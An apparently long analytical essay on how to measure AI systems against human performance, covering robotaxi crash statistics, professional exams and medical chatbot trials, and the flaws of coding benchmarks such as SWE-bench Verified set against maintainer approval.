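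The institute could not calculate a crash rate for any other company, because only Waymo published enough information about its mileage. Cruise's driverless cars, for example, had 41 crashes that people might have reported, but the institute could not convert that count into a rate. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that current data collection is too poor to monitor a large expansion continuously. California's new mileage reports should help, but only in California.

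### What counts as a crash

For most of the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, companies had to tell the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, about any contact with a self-driving car. One company reported a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. The researchers removed duplicates, incidents on private property and other irrelevant cases, which left 372 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. Counting all of them gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate.

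That comparison would be unfair, because people rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They decided that 25 of the 372 would have been reported and 39 might have been, and they counted both groups to be cautious. If they had counted only the definite cases, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate instead of 68% lower. The same cars on the same roads can look much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous, depending on which crashes are counted.

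Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements by looking for signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 16% of the crashes they had coded as not reportable, 42% of those coded as possibly reportable and 68% of those coded as definitely reportable, and concluded that their count was conservative. This isn't clearly right, because across all companies those percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. But police may be more likely to attend a crash when one of the cars has no driver, so the check doesn't show that the count is too low either.

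Counting only crashes that set off an airbag avoids most of this guesswork. Waymo reports 82% fewer of these crashes, the same reduction it reports for injuries. Both organisations therefore find a large reduction under any reasonable definition, though they disagree about its size.

Neither comparison includes freeways. Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the institute's study, so the researchers removed freeway crashes and miles from the human figures. This is fair, but it leaves the cars' safety on freeways unknown. People and Waymo's cars may also have used different mixes of the remaining roads. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower crashes tend to do less harm, so this may explain some of the difference in injuries. Nobody can correct for it properly without knowing how many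 miles people and Waymo's cars drove at each speed limit.

Empty cars also explain some, but not most, of the difference in injuries between Waymo and human drivers. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Of those 31 crashes, 6 involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as those of occupied cars, the total would have been 29 instead of 21. Waymo's rate would still have been about 66% lower than the human rate, compared with 75% lower on the actual count.

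The study period included no fatal crashes. Over 50 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about 1.1 on average, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. The absence of deaths is therefore only weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers, and its lower crash rate is stronger evidence.

### Harm without a crash

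Some of the harm that robotaxis cause never appears in crash statistics. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked state regulators to refuse Waymo permission to operate commercially throughout the city. It described a series of emergency calls about self-driving cars that blocked traffic or drove erratically. The stops lasted from minutes to hours. The authority thought that most stops went unreported because they happened late at night, when few people were around.

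That August, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. A crash count would include the collision but not an ambulance delayed by a stopped car, even if the patient died. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. Such a fault can affect many cars in one city at once, which is worse for ambulances than the same number of breakdowns spread over a year.

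According to the California State Assembly, the DMV had been learning about such stops only from social media and the news. The new reports must include how long each car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same company were stuck nearby. But an immobilisation counts only if the car can't continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, so the reports may miss a car that blocks a street for 20 minutes and then drives away by itself. The Assembly notes that Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips after the power cut, so those stops might not have counted.

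Distance between incidents also omits dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing the road. A car could do this hundreds of times without hitting a child. From July 2026, police in California can issue a notice to the company operating a self-driving car when the car breaks a traffic law, which should provide a count of at least the violations that officers see. That count could warn of danger before anyone is hurt, but it depends on how many officers are watching.

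Robotaxis also drive many miles with no passengers. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, or about 1.9 total miles for each mile with passengers. If the same ratio holds in other cities, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles becomes about 1.3 per million miles with passengers. That is still 66% below Waymo's human baseline of 3.77, even if all the passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, with no empty miles.

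Waymo argues that robotaxis could cause a net increase in crashes only if they raised total driving by more than 80%, but this understates its case. At its published crash rates, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before crashes increased. The extra traffic would still burden everyone else on the road, which a crash rate per mile does not measure.

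### Whether fewer injuries are enough

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, has long argued against judging the cars only by net risk, meaning whether they cause less total harm than human drivers. In an exchange that Ladkin quotes, he calls RAND's paper "dated" and says that later work has explored the limits of such calculations as evidence that the cars are acceptably safe.

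One of Koopman's concerns is that a lower total can hide a transfer of risk, for instance from passengers to pedestrians. The institute's data couldn't rule out a transfer to cyclists. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the confidence interval ran from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. In Waymo's later and much larger dataset, its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93 expected, and 9 that injured cyclists, against 65 expected. These results make a transfer of risk to either group unlikely in Waymo's case, but they don't rule out a transfer within a group, for example from adults to children.

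Koopman also argues that a good average does not excuse negligent driving. A person who runs a red light can't avoid blame by pointing to 20 years without a crash, and Koopman thinks companies should be accountable for their cars in a similar way. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, is examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. In the statistics, this crash counts as one more minor injury, but investigators can ask whether a careful driver would have slowed down earlier and whether the same fault could kill a child next time.

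As Teoh and colleagues point out, the human baseline includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. A car could therefore do better than this average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo accepts that a lower crash rate does not establish that its cars are "safe enough". It says it makes that judgement separately through a safety case, a structured argument based on several kinds of evidence.

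The best reply to Koopman is that fewer serious injuries are a large part of what people want from a safer car. If Waymo's estimate is right, its cars avoided about 55 crashes that would have badly hurt or killed someone. Keeping the cars off the road until nobody could find fault with their driving would have meant accepting those crashes. Waymo cites a RAND model in which introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The model doesn't answer Koopman's objection, because it also compares total harm, but it does show that delay harms people, even though nobody can identify them.

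This reply is a convincing argument for keeping Waymo's cars on the road, but it doesn't justify ignoring their faults, since a company can often fix a fault without withdrawing its fleet, as Waymo tried to do with the school buses. Regulators can also act without shutting down a service. California, which previously could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, can now reduce the number of cars, restrict where and when they drive, or require a person on board until the company fixes the problem.

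## Do exam scores show that an AI system can do a professional's job?

A law graduate who remembers the rules of evidence has usually also spent years writing, arguing and working with other people. A language model may know the same rules without having the skills that people gain from that experience.

### Why the same score can mean different things

In *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*, Roschelle explains that exam makers try out each question on a sample of human candidates, keep it if stronger candidates do better on it than weaker ones, and compare scores on the whole exam with other measures of the same people. These checks don't show that the questions separate good AI systems from bad ones. Roschelle compares language models to a housepainter he met who had learned physics from encyclopedias and knew a great deal, but had gaps that no physicist would have. The comparison is dated,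 since the best models now match doctors on difficult diagnoses, but the point about how exam makers check their questions still holds.

Exam makers also leave out abilities they can assume people have. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, Davis imagines a program that can explain what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but can't tell whether a watermelon can be folded. His examples date from around 2020, and current models handle such questions easily. But he also notes that no test rewards a candidate for answering "I don't know", which doctors and lawyers sometimes need to do.

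Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two populations if members of both who have the same level of the construct have the same chance of getting each score. If X is the score, C the construct and G the population, this means:

P(X | C, G) = P(X | C)

Suppose that legal competence is the average of two skills, recall and judgement. Human candidates average 0 on each, with a standard deviation of 1. The exam measures only recall, and measures it perfectly. Among people, the two skills have a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure). People who score 2 on the exam will then average 1.2 on judgement and 1.6 on competence. If the skills follow a bell curve, 93% of them have better judgement than the average candidate.

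A language model also scores 2, but its judgement is −1, so its competence is 0.5. People with a competence of 0.5 average 0.5 on the exam.

| | Exam score (recall) | Judgement | Competence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average person with an exam score of 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Language model | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Average person with a competence of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The exam is not invariant, because the model scores 1.5 points more than equally competent people. Its score measures recall accurately, but overstates its competence if we assume that recall and judgement go together in the model as they do in people. The same assumption would understate the competence of a model that had better judgement than people with the same score.

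An exam that isn't invariant between people and models may still rank the models correctly, as long as developers improve recall and judgement together.

### The bar exam dispute

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in about the top 10% of candidates. News outlets and legal scholars widely repeated the claim. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where the percentile came from.

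The exam is marked out of 400, with half the marks for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for six essays and two practical tasks. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 for the multiple-choice questions and 140 for the writing. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles for the total score, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. Martínez found a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois that put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July, and GPT-4's score was only at the 68th percentile on the July chart.

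About 23% of July candidates are repeating the exam, so Martínez estimated the scores of first-time candidates alone. He assumed their scores followed a bell curve, took its mean from official data and worked out its spread from the pass rate in New York. On this estimate, GPT-4 scored higher than 62% of first-time candidates.

To compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified as lawyers, Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Of every 100 first-time candidates, about 31 score below 270 and 62 score below GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore did better than 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. Martínez's abstract gives 48%, his figure for a score of 300.

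| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 did worst on the written work, which is probably the part of the exam closest to what lawyers do. Even that score is doubtful, because the graders didn't follow the official procedure. The multiple-choice result is much more reliable. GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct when Martínez ran the questions 50 times, compared with 75.7% in the original test. GPT-4 almost certainly passed, since its true total would be below 270 only if its written score was 28 points too high.

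Martínez corrected the comparison group, but a percentile among people who passed still shows that GPT-4 is comparable to a middling new lawyer only if the exam measures the same ability in GPT-4 as in people. He doubts that it does, because people take the exam from memory, while GPT-4 had trained on so much text that it was in effect taking an open-book exam. Its training data may also have included similar questions. He doubts that the exam is a good proxy even for people, since it tests general principles instead of the law of any one state, and answering multiple-choice questions isn't part of a lawyer's job.

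GPT-4's bar exam percentile is out of date. The three general-purpose models in Descrybe's 2026 comparison answered between 88.5% and 93.5% of 200 bar exam questions correctly, well above GPT-4's 76%. In medicine, *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes near-perfect scores on licensing exams and reasoning models that match or exceed doctors on demanding diagnostic tasks. Models can clearly pass these exams, but whether passing means the same for them as for people is easier to test in medicine than in law, because researchers can compare exam results with what happens to patients.

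### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in Britain up to two scenarios each. Participants listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

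The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so the results are for models that are now more than two years old.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, their answers included at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the model users succeeded, that equals about 47% of cases for the control group.

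The models were much less reliable at choosing the course of action, getting it right in 56.3% of cases on their own. Participants who used them were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action when given the scenario |
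| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Information was lost at several points in the conversations. The models' responses included a relevant condition in about 69% of them, down from 95%, partly because participants left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 participants began with an incomplete message. Only 7 of these mentioned further symptoms later. Participants also had to choose among the model's suggestions. There were about two per conversation, only a third of them were correct, and participants often left the correct one out of their final answer. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a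 dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether the models' scores on exam questions could have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20%.

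The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients, which would be a much cheaper way to test a chatbot. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their results also didn't predict in which scenarios real people would struggle to identify relevant conditions.

The participants worked from written descriptions and were not ill themselves. A person with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The scenarios covered mostly common conditions, which probably helped the control group. Still, the study is strong evidence that a model's medical knowledge doesn't automatically reach the person using it.

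*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* suggests that part of this failure comes from training, which teaches a model to continue the text it receives, so the model may miss what a patient has left out. Models' own advice also often has omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools on cases in which a primary care doctor consults a specialist. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Exams are a poor test for omissions because the questions normally supply the relevant facts, and multiple-choice questions also list the right answer.

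### Chatbots that take the history

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that questions patients before they see a specialist, rather than waiting for them to mention the right symptoms, and then writes a report for the doctor. Patients, health workers and hospital managers in China helped design the chatbot, which ran on a small OpenAI model. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals to use the chatbot alone, with help from staff, or not at all.

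Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot without help and 4.4 minutes for those who hadn't used it, a reduction of 28.7%. The chatbot users also found it easier to communicate with the doctor, rating ease of communication 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44. Staff help with the chatbot made no significant difference, so patients could manage it by themselves.

Doctors rated the chatbot's reports much more useful for coordinating care than those for the control group (3.69 against 1.73), but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so the gap is less impressive than it looks. The trial also mainly measured time and communication, so it is not evidence that patients recovered better. But taking a history is part of a doctor's job that written exams barely test. A small model did it well enough to save doctors time, so good design may have mattered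 more here than a high exam score.

Google has tested a more ambitious chatbot, AMIE, in a primary care clinic. Schaekermann (2026) announced the results in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six conversations. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. Even with no safety stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could be as high as about 3%, by the same reasoning RAND applied to cars without a fatal crash.

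### Help for clinicians in Kenya and Nigeria

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, uses a language model to check its clinicians' work. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. The tool, AI Consult, reads the notes as the clinician fills them in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must look at a red warning before continuing but doesn't have to follow the advice.

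A first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used. Independent doctors read the notes from a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The diagnostic reduction amounts to about one fewer visit with an error in every 18. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the grading instead, the improvements looked larger, at 19% and 22%.

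Patients' own reports differed less. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A later randomised trial at Penda used patients' health as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool still ran on GPT-4o. The notes improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts judged the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the tool, and the odds for the diagnosis were 74% higher.

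Experts also judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. They found that it had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment can reverse the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. For example, one clinic treated 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another treated 90 with it and 585 without.

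The trial therefore didn't show that the tool helps patients recover, but it doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. There was no sign that the tool harmed anyone. Patients were equally satisfied with or without it, and clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly about equally often.

Better notes did not lead to clearly better health, possibly because about 98% of patients did well anyway, which left little room for improvement. Clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 red warnings as safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5%.

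The notes may also have improved more than the care did. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this in two clinics in Nigeria (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A doctor at the clinic examined the patient separately, provided the treatment, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Other doctors, from a university and a teaching hospital, rated some of the plans from the written notes alone.

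The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the model's comments, and most of them found the comments helpful. Doctors who saw only the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also gave mixed results. The revised plans included fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and would not have detected significantly more cases of any of the three.

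Abaluck and colleagues point out that a reviewer who reads only the notes can't tell what the health worker missed or decided not to write down. A language model has the same problem, so it can make a plan more consistent with the notes without making it better suited to the patient. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its comments improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

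The health workers were also poor at sorting good advice from bad. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move testing and prescribing away from the doctor's choices as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the good ones. This weakens the common claim that a professional will catch a system's mistakes.

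Penda's tool may well have worked better than the Nigerian one, since the company had refined it over several versions. But the Nigerian study is a good reason not to treat better notes as proof of better care. None of these clinic results covers the strongest models of 2026, because the Kenyan studies used GPT-4o and the Nigerian visits ended in May 2025.

### What exams are still good for

An exam can still rule out an AI system, since few patients would want advice from one that fails a test of basic medical knowledge. Passing is a much weaker reason to use a system. People have to do more than pass an exam before they can practise. Kenya's clinical officers, for example, study for three years and then work under supervision for another year. A pass mark can be a sensible minimum for them partly because supervisors see how they treat patients. For an AI system, the closest equivalent to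 that supervised year is a trial in clinics.

Exam results are also harder to dispute than users' impressions. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice result to within a tenth of a percentage point, and he corrected its percentile using score charts that Illinois had published. By contrast, all the clinicians with AI Consult who answered Korom and colagues' survey said that it had improved the care they gave. Most of the Nigerian health workers found the model's comments helpful, but the doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement in the care plans.

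Defenders of exams could add that models with higher scores may still give better care, even if no score shows how good that care is. The trials don't settle this. Bean and colleagues found almost no relation between models' performance on exam questions and their results with users, but they tested only three models, too few to show whether higher-scoring models help people more.

Their results suggest that more medical knowledge alone would not have helped much. The models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had all the facts, so perfect knowledge could have prevented only a small share of the users' failures. To help much more, a newer model would have to be better at asking about missing symptoms or at making its best suggestion stand out. Newer models may have improved in these ways, in which case their exam scores and usefulness would have risen together. But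 that would continue only as long as developers kept improving both, and scores already near 100% can't rise much further.

A direct test would randomly assign some clinicians an older model and others a newer one with higher exam scores, then compare their patients' health. If treatment failed for 2% of patients with the older model, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. That is more than twice the size of the randomised trial at Penda, before allowing for differences between clinicians. Developers can test a model on an exam in an afternoon, which helps explain why they still report exam scores much more often than patients' outcomes.

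## Do automatically graded tasks predict useful work?

Comparing two models by patients' health takes thousands of patients. A similar comparison is much easier in software, because researchers can get both test results and a judgment of usefulness for the same piece of work. A model writes a change to a program, automatic tests accept or reject it, and the program's maintainers say whether they would want it.

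### How SWE-bench Verified grades a change

SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of AI companies' announcements after OpenAI released it in August 2024. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that the project's programmers have since resolved. The model gets the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change.

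The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to confirm that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems explained the small gain. It took 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. The reviews found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. One set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation",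 which isn't named in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Another set checks the fixes for three bugs, but the issue describes only one.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because a model struggled with them, so the other 362 are probably better. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If those 82 could be solved only by luck, a flawless programmer would score about 84%, only about three points above the 80.9% that models had already reached.

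Models could exceed that limit if they had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies for knowledge of the benchmark. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification code.

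OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Pass rates on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of these problems were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. Because the errors go in both directions, adding a few points to the score would not correct it.

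### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even perfect tests check only what the code does, while a project's maintainers also have to read it and build on it for years. To measure how much difference this makes, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 code changes. Five models had written the changes, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

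The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Maintainers are evidently not very consistent, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the approval rate was still 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests. Together, the adjusted and unadjusted results imply that the models passed the tests on about 57% of problems, and that maintainers would have accepted the models' changes on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

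The adjustment rests on only 47 human changes, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The true approval rate for such changes could plausibly be between about 55% and 80%, which would put the gap between 16 and 29 points.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to solve the problem. On many problems where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Claude 4 Opus passed them and fell short only on code quality. Test scores and maintainer approvals both rose from older models to newer ones, so the test scores were a fair guide to whether models were improving, though they overstated how often their changes were good enough to approve. METR found weak evidence that approvals were rising more slowly than test scores, but this result depended on which models it included.

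An earlier METR comparison, from August 2025, found a wider gap on larger tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks whose human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. It passed the tests on 38% of them, but METR's reviewers judged none of its changes ready to merge. A longer change can break a project's unwritten rules in more places, which may explain part of the difference. However, the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, and METR warns against comparing the two studies directly.

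### Grading for a merge

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has tried to put the maintainers' standards into the test. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the previous version, whose grading combines hidden tests with the maintainer's own criteria for matters such as style and the project's conventions. A change that fails a "blocking" criterion scores zero, and any other change receives a weighted total. This is close to the division of labour between experts and formulas that Dawes recommended.

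FrontierCode deliberately leaves some requirements unstated. For example, an issue may report a bug in one part of a program when a neighbouring part has the same bug, and a thorough programmer would fix both. OpenAI had counted tests for unstated requirements as a flaw in SWE-bench Verified. Cognition answers that a good programmer could work these requirements out from the instructions and the existing code. That seems right for the neighbouring bug but wrong for an arbitrary function name, so someone has to decide for every task which requirements a programmer could reasonably infer.

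| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The two versions put 24 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 11 points in version 1.1 to 28 in version 2.0. A buyer who looked only at version 1.1 would have thought these models much more alike. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that its newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest score in the company's comparison.

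A score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of the changes met all the blocking criteria, because no change can score above 100%. The share is higher if some of those changes lost marks elsewhere. Maintainers would not necessarily merge the same share, and the grading standard may be stricter than the one they apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the one the project accepted, partly because Cognition's reviewers found mistakes in the accepted one. Judging how far the models have to go would require human programmers' scores on the same tasks, which METR's 68% suggests would be well below 100%.

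### Effects on working programmers

Code that a maintainer would reject can still save time. In METR's comparison, each model had one attempt and no feedback, while people usually revise a change after the first review. Some of the rejected changes may have needed only a few more minutes' work. To learn whether a tool helps, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who don't.

In early 2025, METR measured how AI affected the work of 16 experienced developers on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. METR later noted that the best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so a respectable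 test score coincided with slower work in this study.

Those tools are now nearly two years old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thought the real savings were probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others had declined to take part.

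This problem gets worse as the tools get better, because a trial needs people who will work without the tool, and those who benefit most from it are the least willing to. In its February 2026 progress report, METR mentions another method, the automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents (AI systems that do programming tasks on their own). This method needs no control group, but the analyst must estimate how long a person would have taken. It can also overstate the benefit, because people use agents for projects they would never have spent their own time on.

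METR has also tried to assess the effect of AI on a whole company's research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. This estimate is much closer to what people want to know than a benchmark score is, but it is harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. By contrast, anyone can inspect the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which is how OpenAI showed that many were faulty.

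### Paid work outside software

Few other jobs come with automatic tests, so evaluators have to ask people whether the work is good. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and the model succeeds if they rate its work at least as good. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded 47.6% of the time. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

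Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including animation, architecture and video games. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

Both standards compare the AI with a paid professional, so most of the difference between 47.6% and 2.5% probably comes from the tasks. GDPval's tasks mostly involve producing documents, and the model receives the background material it needs. The freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average and often required several kinds of files that had to work together. An employer who took either number as the share of professional work that AI can do would be misled about most jobs. These results are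 also about a year old, and today's models are far more capable.

GDPval's success rate also doesn't show how bad the failures are. A report that is slightly duller than the professional's counts as a loss, and so does one with an error that would cost the client a lot of money. An employer who has to pay for the mistakes would want to count the two kinds of loss separately.

### From research tasks to research

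OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how coding agents affect the company's research, estimates how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the results. In October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models for users.

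These tasks have the advantage over a benchmark of being real, but the researchers choose which ones to give the agents. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks suit an agent. Success rates also leave out cost. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used as much as $23,000.

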